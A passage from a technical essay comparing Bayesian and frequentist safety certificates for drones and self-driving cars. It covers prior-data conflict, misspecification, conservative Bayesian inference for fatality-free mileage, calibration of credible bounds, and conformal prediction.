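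*Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) suggests responding to prior-data conflict by switching to a weaker prior. A uniform prior cannot fail the check, because it makes every count equally likely. But weakening the prior only until the conflict disappears is not safe. With 2 collisions in 100 flights, a Beta(1, 345) prior just passes the check, but its credible bound of 1.4 percent is still below the true rate. The engineer should also choose the sequence of weaker priors before the test, because a prior chosen to suit the data no longer represents a belief held before seeing them.

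The linearly updating intervals that Suilen and colleagues use build the response into the calculation. Suppose the engineer believes that the collision rate is between 0.05 and 0.15 percent, and that this belief is worth between 100 and 1,000 flights. In the basic form of the rule, each end of the interval uses whichever strength makes the interval wider:

$$\left[\frac{1000\times 0.0005+2}{1100},\ \frac{100\times 0.0015+2}{200}\right] = [0.23\%,\ 1.08\%].$$

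The interval is now more than eight times as wide. If the drone had collided once in 1,000 flights, as the engineer expected, the interval would have narrowed by half.

The wider interval is a sign of a problem, but it still excludes the true rate of 2 percent. Suilen's version also applies its conflict test to all outcomes of an action together. With only two outcomes, both ends of the interval switch to the lower strength, and the interval moves towards the data but narrows. It can widen when an action has three or more outcomes.

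### Failures that both certificates share

Replacing the prior with a frequentist calculation does not protect a certificate from a wrong likelihood. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show what happens to the posterior if none of the candidate models is correct. Under suitable conditions, it concentrates around the candidate $P^*$ that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution $P_0$:

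$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\ \int \log\frac{p_0}{p}\,dP_0.$$

This divergence is the average amount by which the true distribution's log-likelihood exceeds the candidate's. The closest candidate can still give the right answer to the engineer's question. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal measurement errors can still recover the underlying function.

A wrong model can also give the posterior the wrong spread. Let $D$ be the average curvature of the assumed log-likelihood and $V$ the actual variance of its slope. The posterior variance approaches $D^{-1}$, while the estimate's actual variance across datasets is $D^{-1}VD^{-1}$, called the sandwich covariance. The two are equal if the model is right. If it is wrong, *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) warns that credible sets need not match confidence sets no matter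 how much data there is, even if the posterior concentrates on the correct value.

**Dependent trials** can reduce a certificate's coverage below its stated level. Suppose the tester flies the drone ten times a day, and shared weather gives outcomes on the same day a correlation of 0.2. The observed collision rate is still right on average, but its variance is $1+9\times 0.2 = 2.8$ times what the binomial formula implies. After many days of testing, a 95 percent credible bound has a coverage of about 84 percent, and more days do not improve it. The Clopper-Pearson bound has about the same coverage because it assumes the same binomial distribution. In the extreme case where all ten flights on a day have the same outcome, 100 collision-free flights provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, and the exact bound should be 25.9 percent instead of 2.95 percent.

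**Changed conditions** invalidate both certificates. If all the test flights are in calm air, even a perfect estimate of their collision rate does not describe flights in strong wind. Suilen and colleagues tested such a change by swapping the transition probabilities in their 30-state chain partway through learning. They left PAC intervals out of this experiment because their guarantee becomes meaningless when the distribution changes.

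Their linearly updating intervals could adapt once they capped the strength of the prior, which stops old data from accumulating unlimited weight. This was the only method they tested that found the best policy both before and after the change, and a lower cap made it adapt faster. However, the cap also keeps the estimate from settling down if the environment stays the same. The method recovers only after it has collected data under the new conditions, so it does not protect the first flights in the wind.

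**Wrong noise tails** affect the GP bands. Suppose a sensor fault makes one of 100 clearance readings at the same gain 6 units too high. The posterior mean rises by 0.06. At a fixed time, the half-width at that gain was 0.048 for the Bayesian band and 0.050 for the tighter of the two frequentist bands, so the error could shift either band enough that it no longer contains the true value. Scampicchio and colleagues describe a Bayesian alternative based on the Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails make it more robust to outliers, but its bound is looser than the Gaussian one.

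### Which guarantee deployment needs

Scampicchio and colleagues advise engineers to use non-Bayesian bounds when a controller needs a robust safety guarantee. A Bayesian bound may be wrong for unusual machines if the prior gives them a low enough probability, and engineers test partly to find such machines. For example, the operator of the drone with a 2 percent collision rate gains nothing from a certificate that is right for most of the manufacturer's other aircraft.

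For trial counts, I find no good answer to this argument unless there is strong evidence for the prior.

The exact bound assumes only that flights are independent and share one collision rate, and a tester can do much to make both true. It also requires relatively few flights. Certifying a 1 percent limit takes 299 flights without a collision, and a drone with a true rate of 2 percent would manage that about once in 420 attempts. With the Beta(1, 999) prior, the same drone would pass before its first flight, because the prior alone is enough to meet the limit.

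The argument is weaker for Gaussian processes, where "every possible system" means every function whose norm is below the limit. Tokmak and colleagues call the assumption of a known limit highly unrealistic. If the engineer guesses the limit, the guarantee may not cover the real drone.

Bayesians reply that an operator has to decide whether to fly this drone, given this record. Coverage describes what would happen over repeated tests, most of which never take place. Only a posterior gives the probability that the drone is safe given the data, and the operator needs that probability to weigh the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of not flying.

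This reply correctly describes what the operator wants to know, but it does not make the manufacturer's answer correct. After 2 collisions in 100 flights, the manufacturer's posterior predicts about 3 collisions in the next 1,000 flights, while the true rate implies 20. The reply is much stronger for a regulator who approves hundreds of drone types and keeps records of how earlier ones performed. Those records can support a prior, and the regulator may reasonably care about the share of all approvals that turn out to be wrong. Even so, the error rate could be low on average but high among the most dangerous types.

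Another argument for Bayesian bounds is that they protect more in practice because engineers actually compute them. Lederer and colleagues object that the usual frequentist GP bounds depend on constants that are too difficult to calculate for real tasks. Engineers then replace the proven factor with a convenient constant, as they did in the SafeOpt implementations, which leaves them with no guarantee. Capone and colleagues add that their method for unknown kernel settings has no direct frequentist counterpart, which they consider a strong argument for the Bayesian view.

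There is good evidence for this habit, but it favours Bayesian bounds less clearly than the argument implies. Capone and colleagues had a proven Bayesian factor but replaced it with the same constant because the proven factor was too large to be practical. Frequentist bounds are also sometimes usable, since Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed without using a prior.

A bound that is too loose is also easier to notice than one that is too low, because it stops the drone from being approved. When a wrong prior makes the bound too low, the certificate looks normal, and the same is true of a frequentist GP bound with too low a norm limit. For functions, the better assumption is therefore the one the engineer can support with physical evidence, such as a limit on how quickly clearance can change with the gain.

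## Taking the worst case over a set of priors

A manufacturer with long experience of reliable aircraft may be able to defend one statement about a new drone, such as 90 percent confidence that it meets its design target. A Beta prior assumes much more, because it assigns a probability to every range of collision rates. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the statements that the assessor can defend. Of all the priors consistent with those statements, it uses the one whose posterior is least favourable to the claim. Researchers developed CBI for systems such as nuclear protection software and later extended it to self-driving cars.

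### How many miles without a fatality

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. If there are no deaths, the Clopper-Pearson equation is $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, and setting $p = 1.09\times10^{-8}$ gives $n$ = 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

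The same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because these events are more frequent. But the figure for fatalities assumes no deaths, and even safe cars will eventually be involved in one. If the cars are really 20 percent safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that they are safer at all. That would take about 500 years.

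Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need evidence besides road tests. Zhao and colleagues use CBI to take such evidence into account. For example, a car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop without relying on machine learning. Engineers can verify this system by conventional methods, which may justify some confidence in the car before it goes on the road.

### The least favourable prior

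Let $\theta$ be the car's true fatality rate per mile. The assessor states two beliefs:

$$\Pr[\theta\le\epsilon]=q,\qquad \Pr[\theta\ge p_{\min}]=1.$$

The engineering goal $\epsilon$ is the rate the developers aimed for, and $q$ is the assessor's confidence that they achieved it. The floor $p_{\min}$ is the lowest rate that current vehicles could have, which is above zero because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. In the main example, the goal is one hundredth of the human rate, $q$ is 90 percent and the floor is $10^{-15}$.

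Theorem 1 of Zhao and colleagues gives the lowest posterior probability that $\theta$ is at most $p$, over all priors that satisfy these beliefs. After $k$ fatalities in $n$ miles, and for any limit $p$ above the goal, it is

$$c=\frac{q\,L(x_1)}{q\,L(x_1)+(1-q)\,L(x_2)},\qquad L(x)=x^k(1-x)^{n-k}.$$

Here $x_1$ is the rate between $p_{\min}$ and $\epsilon$ that makes the record least likely, and $x_2$ is the rate above $p$ that makes it most likely. If $p$ is below the goal, the lowest probability is zero.

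The worst prior therefore has only two points. With no fatalities, we can see why by starting with any permitted prior and making it less favourable in three steps:

1. Move any probability between $\epsilon$ and $p$ to rates above $p$. It counted in favour of the claim, but the assessor never said that any probability lay there.
2. Move all the probability below the goal up to $\epsilon$. Of the rates that meet the goal, this one is the least likely to produce a clean record, so the record supports it least.
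3. Gather the remaining probability just above $p$. Of the rates that break the limit, these are the most likely to produce a clean record.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, and the two-point prior is only the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. The assessor therefore doesn't have to believe that a car's fatality rate can take only two values. They also show that if the assessor divides the range of rates into ever finer intervals and assigns a probability to each, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a complete prior.

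### Where the 69 million miles come from

With a clean record, the formula is easiest to read as odds:

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n},$$
$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-q)}{(1-c)\,q}.$$

A prior confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and the certificate requires 19 to 1. The test only has to roughly double the odds, so $n$ is $\ln(19/9)$ divided by $1.079\times10^{-8}$, or 69 million miles. An assessor with 10 percent prior confidence starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

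The table gives the formula's results for other levels of prior confidence. The last column shows how often a car with a fatality rate just above the human rate would complete the test without a fatality.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Fatality-free miles needed | Chance that a car just above the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| 80% | 144 million | 21% |
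| 50% | 273 million | 5.1% |
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| Frequentist bound, no prior | 275 million | 5.0% |

CBI needs fewer miles than the frequentist test only if the prior confidence is above about 49 percent. When it saves miles, it loses the frequentist guarantee. With 90 percent prior confidence, for example, a car slightly more dangerous than human drivers would get the "95 percent" certificate almost half the time.

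The certificate is conservative in a different sense. Suppose 90 percent of car designs meet the goal. Of the designs that complete 69 million miles without a fatality, at least 95 percent will be no worse than human drivers, whatever the other 10 percent are like. But if only half the designs meet the goal and the rest have fatality rates just above that of human drivers, about 32 percent of the certificates will be wrong.

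The strictness of the goal affects the number of miles required much less than the confidence in the goal does. If the goal were only ten times stricter than the human rate, the assessor would need 76 million miles instead of 69 million.

### Claims close to the goal

The required mileage grows without bound as the claimed limit $p$ approaches the goal $\epsilon$, because the formula divides by $p-\epsilon$. With 90 percent prior confidence, claiming a limit of twice the goal takes 6.9 billion fatality-free miles, about half the frequentist figure. If the claimed limit is less than about a third above the goal, CBI needs more miles than the frequentist test.

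Under this method, no amount of testing supports a claim stricter than the goal. The assessor said that the rate was probably at most $\epsilon$, but not how far below. Some permitted priors therefore give no probability to any rate below the claimed limit, and data cannot raise a probability of zero. A frequentist can make a stricter claim with enough testing, although even a bound equal to the goal would take 27 billion fatality-free miles. Zhao and colleagues consider the restriction a strength, since the conclusion never goes beyond what the assessor was willing to state. An assessor with evidence for a stricter limit can add that limit as a further belief.

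### The reversal after a fatality

A single fatality can make CBI require more miles than the frequentist method. For the human-rate claim, one fatality raises the frequentist requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million, while the CBI requirement with 90 percent prior confidence rises from 69 million to 1.56 billion.

The increase is so large because the worst prior changes with the record. After a clean record, it puts the good car's fatality rate at the goal, but after a fatality it puts that rate at the floor of $10^{-15}$, because a nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone. The fatality is then about 11 million times more likely for a car at the human rate than for the good car, and more than a billion clean miles are needed to outweigh that.

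Zhao and colleagues compare four methods in two examples with fatalities. The table gives the miles needed for 95 percent confidence.

| Method | 43 fatalities, limit $8.72\times10^{-9}$ | 1 fatality, limit $4.12\times10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 4.97 billion | 243 million |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| CBI, 90% prior confidence | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

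The first row makes CBI look worse than it is because its figures come from Kalra and Paddock's significance test. That test only has to show that the rate is below the human rate, which is a weaker requirement than the limit at the top of the column. An exact frequentist bound at those limits needs about as many miles as the uniform prior, so CBI requires roughly 12 times as many miles as the exact bound in the first example and 3.4 times as many in the second.

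The floor accounts for much of this excess. Raising it from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-12}$ would reduce the CBI figures to about 45 billion and 2.2 billion miles. The floor has no effect when the record is clean, so an assessor might set it very low as a precaution and discover only after a fatality that this increases the required mileage.

CBI is therefore most useful for failures that developers expect never to see. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) uses it for the probability that an underwater robot fails catastrophically. For ordinary failures, which produce plenty of data, the paper uses an interval that widens when data contradict the prior.

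### A new city or a new software version

After a fatal crash, a company will probably change the software, so the earlier miles will have been driven by a different version. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the change may also make the fatality data obsolete. A similar problem arises when a car with a good safety record in one city moves to another.

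The 2020 paper handles both cases with a joint prior over the old rate and the new one. The assessor keeps the earlier beliefs about version A and adds a confidence $r$ that version B is no worse. Suppose version A has driven $n_A$ miles and version B $n_B$ miles, all without a fatality. The lowest posterior probability that version B's rate is at most $p$ is then

$$c=\frac{G}{G+H+J},$$
$$G=(q+r-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B},$$
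$$H=(1-q)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B},$$
$$J=(1-r)(1-p_{\min})^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}.$$

The three terms correspond to the three points of the worst prior. In $G$ both versions just meet the goal, in $H$ both are at the limit, and in $J$ version A is nearly perfect but version B is at the limit. If $q+r$ is 1 or less, the lowest probability is zero.

Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles that its own certificate required. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, version B needs no testing. At 99 percent confidence it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 percent about 170 million. Version B needs far more miles than version A in the 80 percent case, even though the assessor thinks it is probably at least as safe, because the assessor started with 90 percent confidence that version A met a very strict goal but has only the comparison with version A to support version B.

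A very long clean record for version A eventually increases the testing that version B needs. The record makes it more likely that version A is nearly perfect, and the doubt in $J$ is about whether version B is too. At 99 percent confidence, version B needs no miles of its own if version A has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles without a fatality. Above 14 billion miles, version B needs testing again.

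### Why no prior is conservative for every question

The worst prior depends on the quantity of interest, so Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing one worst prior for every safety question produces optimistic answers. For confidence in a limit, the worst prior gives the bad car a rate just above the limit. For the expected fatality rate, it gives the bad car a rate that depends on the length of the record. A higher rate would raise the average more, but a clean record would be stronger evidence against it.

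The error can be large. Suppose an assessor has 10 percent prior confidence that the car meets the goal and sees 250 million fatality-free miles. The prior that maximises the expected fatality rate places the bad car at $8.5\times10^{-9}$ per mile, which is below the human rate. If the assessor reuses this prior to calculate confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, the result is 100 percent, while the correct worst case is 62 percent.

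The worst prior also depends on the data and on the statistical model. All the mileage figures so far assume that every mile carries the same risk and is independent of the others.

### Doubts about independent tests

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt that independence. Its model has two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if the two are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. The assessor states some confidence that the tests are positively correlated, and CBI finds the worst joint prior.

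With any such doubt, a long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence in the system. The worst prior includes a system whose first test fails with a probability equal to the limit, and whose later tests all have the same result as the first. If the limit is one in 10,000, this system completes a clean run of any length with probability 99.99 percent. A system that just meets its goal would almost certainly fail in a long enough run, so a longer clean record increasingly favours the correlated system. In practice, a similar record would result if every test input were too easy or the checking program missed failures.

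Suppose software with a goal of one failure in 100,000 uses passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the 99 percent bound is $4.7\times10^{-5}$. With a prior probability of 0.35 percent that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

Confidence does not collapse if the software is simple enough that it might contain no faults, because the absence of faults would also explain a failure-free run of any length. But with 70 percent prior confidence that there are no faults and 10 percent that the tests are positively correlated, confidence can never rise above about 87.5 percent. To reach 95 percent, the assessor would need evidence about the tests themselves that reduces the 10 percent figure to below 3.7 percent.

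A few failures can remove the ceiling, because they show that the results are not all the same. Confidence can then approach 100 percent if enough successes follow, although this takes many more tests. A system with a few early failures can therefore end up with a better certificate than one with a perfect record. This results from taking the worst case and is not a reason to prefer the system that failed.

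### Records that leave out the type of failure

Records with too little detail are a further problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a self-driving car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Many records do not distinguish between the two, partly because it is hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary when nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

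With no failures, it makes no difference whether the record includes the type of error. After one failure, leaving the type out can make a certificate far too optimistic, even if the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) throughout. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. To restore 95 percent confidence, the assessor needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions if the record gives the type of error, but only about 9 billion if it does not.

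The difference comes from how a good monitor behaves under the worst prior. When the record gives only the total number of errors, only the monitor's total error rate matters, and one error in so many decisions is not very surprising. When the record also gives the type of error, such as a missed danger, the worst prior can be one under which a good monitor makes almost all its errors by intervening unnecessarily. A missed danger is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor sets a floor only for the total error rate and not for each type, no number of further successes restores any confidence.

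The size of the gap depends on the length of the record. With the figures from the mileage example and a floor for each type of error, a record that includes the type would require only about 5 percent more trials after one failure. Without separate floors, the result is more troubling, because confidence falls to zero however short the record is.

CBI's guarantee holds across priors only for the same data and the same model, so it does not protect against leaving out data. When the types of the failures are unknown, Salako and Muhammad offer a safe alternative in which the assessor calculates the worst-case confidence for every possible division of the failures between the two types and reports the lowest.

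### Evidence for the prior confidence

CBI removes arbitrary assumptions about the shape of the prior, but the most serious criticism of it is that the saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from the figure of 90 percent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that knowledge from earlier systems may not carry over, since even small changes to software can significantly change its behaviour.

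Zhao and colleagues reply that the figure can come from experience. The assessor starts with the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults, and lowers it to allow for weaknesses in the record. Failure-free simulation can raise it again. This is reasonable for simple backup systems with a long history, but road records cannot confirm the figure when the goal is 100 times stricter than human drivers' fatality rate. It would take 27 billion fatality-free miles to show with 95 percent confidence that a single earlier car met that goal.

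A less ambitious goal is easier to check but reduces the miles required of a new car by less. If the goal is half the human fatality rate, 550 million fatality-free miles would confirm that an earlier car met it. With 90 percent prior confidence that the new car meets that goal, it would need 137 million miles, half the frequentist figure.

The number of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car, has been falling. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and a trend over many updates does not show that the latest update improved the car. A forecast from the trend could supply the prior confidence if past forecasts made with, say, 99 percent confidence had usually proved right, but researchers have rarely checked this.

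Experts can supply the prior confidence through a formal procedure. Salako and Muhammad explain that such procedures aim to make judgements transparent and reproducible, not to recover an objective prior. If experts can defend several values, the assessor should check whether the conclusion depends on which one is used. The mileage claim does, because lowering the prior confidence from 90 to 80 percent doubles the required distance.

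These replies do not justify 90 percent for a new kind of car, and Zhao and colleagues accept that more investigation is needed into how to support such strong beliefs. But CBI states the disputed assumption as one number, so a regulator can ask for the evidence behind it and recalculate the mileage with a lower one. That is much easier than arguing about the shape of a Beta distribution.

A company can also start with a small fleet, so that fewer people are exposed to the risk while it gathers evidence if its initial confidence was too high. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for doing this, called confidence bootstrapping. CBI gives a lower bound on the probability that the small fleet will complete a limited period without failure. Each safe period strengthens the prediction for the next and can justify a larger fleet.

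## Adjusting Bayesian bounds until their coverage is right

An engineer who cannot defend a prior can still use it to compute a bound, estimate how often such bounds are right, and correct them. Most methods of this kind follow the same loop:

1. Choose a prior, a model and one quantity to adjust, such as the credible level, the weight of the prior or the scaling factor of a GP band.
2. Compute the bound for many datasets where the right answer is available, from simulation, from resampling the real data (the bootstrap) or from held-out measurements.
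3. Count how often the bound is correct.
4. Make the bound more cautious if coverage is below the target and less cautious if it is above, then return to step 2.

The result is only as reliable as the datasets in step 2. Simulated datasets can cover every violation rate that matters, but they depend on an assumed model. Bootstrap and held-out data come from the real system and reflect only the conditions during collection.

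### Coverage at every violation rate

For a collision count, the tester can calculate the bound's coverage exactly at every collision rate. After 100 flights, the 95 percent Jeffreys bound covers rates just above 1.90 percent only 85 percent of the time. Raising the credible level to 98.6 percent brings coverage to at least 95 percent at every rate below 50 percent.

The correction removes the whole advantage of the Jeffreys prior. The bound for a clean record rises from 1.90 to 2.95 percent, which is the Clopper-Pearson bound. After three collisions, it rises from 6.9 to 8.5 percent, while Clopper-Pearson gives 7.6 percent. The adjusted bound is looser there because the same credible level applies to every record, and the clean record needs the largest correction. No bound, Bayesian or otherwise, can be lower than Clopper-Pearson for any record if it rises with the number of collisions and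 keeps 95 percent coverage at every collision rate.

Bayesian intervals are more useful where the frequentist alternative is itself approximate. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (Ouyang, Gong and Bondell, 2026) estimates a new policy's average reward from data collected under another policy. The usual frequentist interval relies on a chi-squared approximation that is accurate only for large samples. In 10,000 simulated datasets, credible intervals from a flat prior had coverage closer to the stated level when samples were small. The chi-squared intervals were about 10 percent wider on average, yet for one of the two policies they covered the true value too rarely, because many were too narrow and a few were very wide. The simulation used one artificial environment, so it does not establish coverage in others.

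### Priors that match coverage

Another approach builds the correction into the prior. A probability matching prior gives credible bounds whose coverage approaches the stated level quickly as the number of observations $n$ grows, whatever the parameter's true value. *Objective Priors* (2011) calls a prior first-order matching if the coverage error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for most priors. In a model with one unknown parameter, only the Jeffreys prior is first-order matching.

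The reason is easiest to see on a scale where the estimate is equally precise at every value of the parameter. For a collision rate, that scale is the arcsine of its square root. A uniform prior on this scale puts the 95 percent credible bound 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, the same place as the frequentist bound. Converting the uniform prior back to the original scale gives the Jeffreys prior.

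This argument treats the data as continuous, and *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns that the result must be applied carefully to counts. Average coverage can hide the problem. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) gives a mean coverage of 95.1 percent for the 95 percent Jeffreys interval with 20 trials. But coverage at particular true rates can be much lower.

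A computer can also search for a matching prior. *Existence of matching priors on compact spaces* (2020) starts from a uniform prior and repeatedly adjusts it. For two trials and a relaxed form of credible region, coverage was within 1.3 percentage points of the target after one step. The paper does not prove that the search ends near a true matching prior, and with three or more trials the search produced larger regions than ones its authors had constructed by hand.

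### Calibrating the spread of a posterior

Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, leave the prior alone and change the weight of the data. They raise the likelihood to a power $\omega$:

$$p_\omega(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{\omega}\,\pi(\theta).$$

A smaller $\omega$ widens the posterior. For example, suppose an engineer assumes measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 when it is really 0.2. With a flat prior, the correct $\omega$ is the ratio of the variances, $0.01/0.04 = 0.25$, which doubles the width of the interval.

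Since the engineer doesn't know the real noise, the algorithm estimates coverage with the bootstrap. It computes a credible region from each resampled dataset and counts how many regions contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the truth. If $\hat c$ is this share and $1-\delta$ the target, the next weight is

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \kappa_t\big[\hat c(\omega_t)-(1-\delta)\big],$$

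with steps $\kappa_t$ that shrink over time. In a regression test with 100 data points, the calibrated 95 percent intervals had 95 percent coverage for both coefficients. They were about 9 and 15 percent shorter than intervals from a normal approximation.

The method can correct for some wrong likelihoods. When ten flights a day shared the same weather, the variance of the collision rate was 2.8 times what the binomial formula implies, so the right weight is about $1/2.8$, or 0.36. The tester can find this weight with the bootstrap only by resampling whole days. Resampling single flights removes the correlation between flights on the same day, so the uncorrected bound appears to have the right coverage.

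A single weight cannot correct a posterior with the wrong shape. Syring and Martin show this with a simplified likelihood that treats pairs of measurements as independent. Calibration reduced its weight to 0.015, which made the posterior's spread correct for the mean but too wide for the variance. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) adjusts the whole covariance matrix and proves that coverage is correct in the limit of large samples.

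The bootstrap also fails when no collisions are observed, which is the result safety engineers most hope for. After 100 flights without a collision, every resampled dataset also has no collisions, and the estimate used in place of the true rate is zero. Any positive upper bound exceeds this estimate, so estimated coverage is 100 percent for every weight $\omega$. The algorithm would keep raising $\omega$, and the bound would shrink towards zero without any new evidence.

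### A prior made of AI predictions

O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, provide a direct test of bootstrap calibration. They estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms from 1,000 images labelled by people, and use a computer vision model's labels for other images as a prior. The prior's weight $\alpha$ is the number of human labels that the AI labels count for. If people label a share $\bar y$ as spirals and the AI a share $\bar y_{\text{AI}}$, the posterior mean is

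$$\frac{1000\,\bar y+\alpha\,\bar y_{\text{AI}}}{1000+\alpha}.$$

A larger weight narrows the interval but pulls it towards any error in the AI labels. The aim is to find the largest weight for which a 90 percent credible interval still has 90 percent coverage. All 16,743 images have human labels, so coverage can be checked against the true share, about 26 percent. Simulation with this true share allowed a weight of about 200, whereas the bootstrap suggested 783.

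One reason may be that the paper's bootstrap, as described, checks whether each interval contains the mean of its own resampled dataset, while Syring and Martin check whether it contains the mean of the original data. The paper's check leaves out sampling error, so with no AI labels at all, it would give 100 percent coverage for an ordinary 90 percent interval.

The better check would still be unreliable with 1,000 labels. By a normal approximation, a maximum weight of 200 corresponds to an error of about 3.1 percentage points in the AI's share, while an error of 1.6 points would allow a weight of 783. The human-labelled sample has a standard error of 1.4 points, so sampling error could make an error of 3.1 points look like one of 1.6. The check would then allow a weight of 783, and the 90 percent interval would cover the true share only about two thirds of the time.

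O'Hagan and Ročková also tried choosing the weight that makes the interval as wide as one from a frequentist method that corrects the AI's errors. The resulting weight, 753, is similar to the bootstrap figure but doesn't confirm it, because matching the width doesn't correct the centre of the interval. Estimated calibration is least reliable when the sample is small, which is also when the prior adds most, because a small sample is a poor check on the prior's bias.

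### Gaussian processes with a second set of kernel settings

A GP band can be too narrow in some places and too wide in others, so multiplying the whole band by one factor is a crude correction. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) fits the kernel twice. The first fit gives the posterior mean $\mu$ in the usual way. The second gives a new standard deviation $\sigma_\vartheta$, whose kernel settings $\vartheta$ only set the band's width.

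The method holds back part of the data for the second fit. For each candidate $\vartheta$, it divides every held-out error $y_i-\mu(x_i)$ by $\sigma_\vartheta(x_i)$ and sorts the results. The scaling factor $\beta$ is the value that leaves the desired share of them below it. Among all settings, the method chooses those that keep the band closest to the mean:

$$\min_\vartheta\ \sum_i \beta(\vartheta)^2\,\sigma_\vartheta(x_i)^2.$$

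The table gives the average width of 95 percent intervals over 100 repetitions. The rescaled GP keeps the original kernel settings and adjusts only the factor.

| Dataset | Ordinary GP | Rescaled GP | Two sets of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 7.4 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Yacht resistance | 11 | 2.3 | 0.76 |
| Concrete strength | 11 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| Wine quality | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

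The ordinary intervals were much too wide on these datasets, so calibration made them less conservative. The two calibrated methods had similar calibration errors, which means the extra narrowing came from changing the kernel settings.

The theorem states that coverage is within $1/(N+1)$ of the target, where $N$ is the number of held-out points. Its proof is weak where it takes a result established for settings fixed in advance and applies it to settings chosen because they give narrow bands on the same held-out points. Some of those settings may give narrow bands by luck. The experiments suggest that the effect is small, but a certificate would need fresh data to set the final $\beta$.

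The paper also compares the method with an earlier one by Capone, Lederer and Hirche, which places a prior on the length scales. When both were set to contain every point in the house-price data, the newer method reduced the average width of the band from 28.3 to 1.2, but the share of points outside it rose from 0.02 to 0.38 percent. This makes the newer method a poor choice for a band that should never fail, unless an occasional failure is harmless.

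### Conformal correction

Conformal prediction provides a cleaner version of calibration on held-out data. It can correct any model, including a badly wrong Bayesian one. For the drone, the split version works as follows:

1. Fit the GP to some of the flights and set aside $n$ others.
2. Give each of these $n$ flights a score, for example the predicted clearance minus the measured clearance, divided by the posterior standard deviation. A high score means that the prediction was too optimistic.
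3. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error. If this position is greater than $n$, set $\hat q$ to infinity.
4. For a new flight, report the lower bound $\mu(x)-\hat q\,\sigma(x)$ on the measured clearance.

The proof assumes only that the $n$ old flights and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 100 flights and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\hat q$ is the 96th smallest score.

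A worse prior makes the bound wider but doesn't make it invalid. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends using the model's posterior predictive density as the score. If the Bayesian model is right and some technical conditions hold, no other method with the same coverage has a lower average loss. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reweights posterior samples as if the new point were already in the dataset, so no data has to be set aside.

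The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new flights, but an engineer has only one calibration set. If that set has 100 flights, the bound has a 44 percent chance of covering less than 95 percent of new flights. To be 95 percent confident that coverage is at least 95 percent, the engineer has to set $\hat q$ to the 99th smallest score instead of the 96th.

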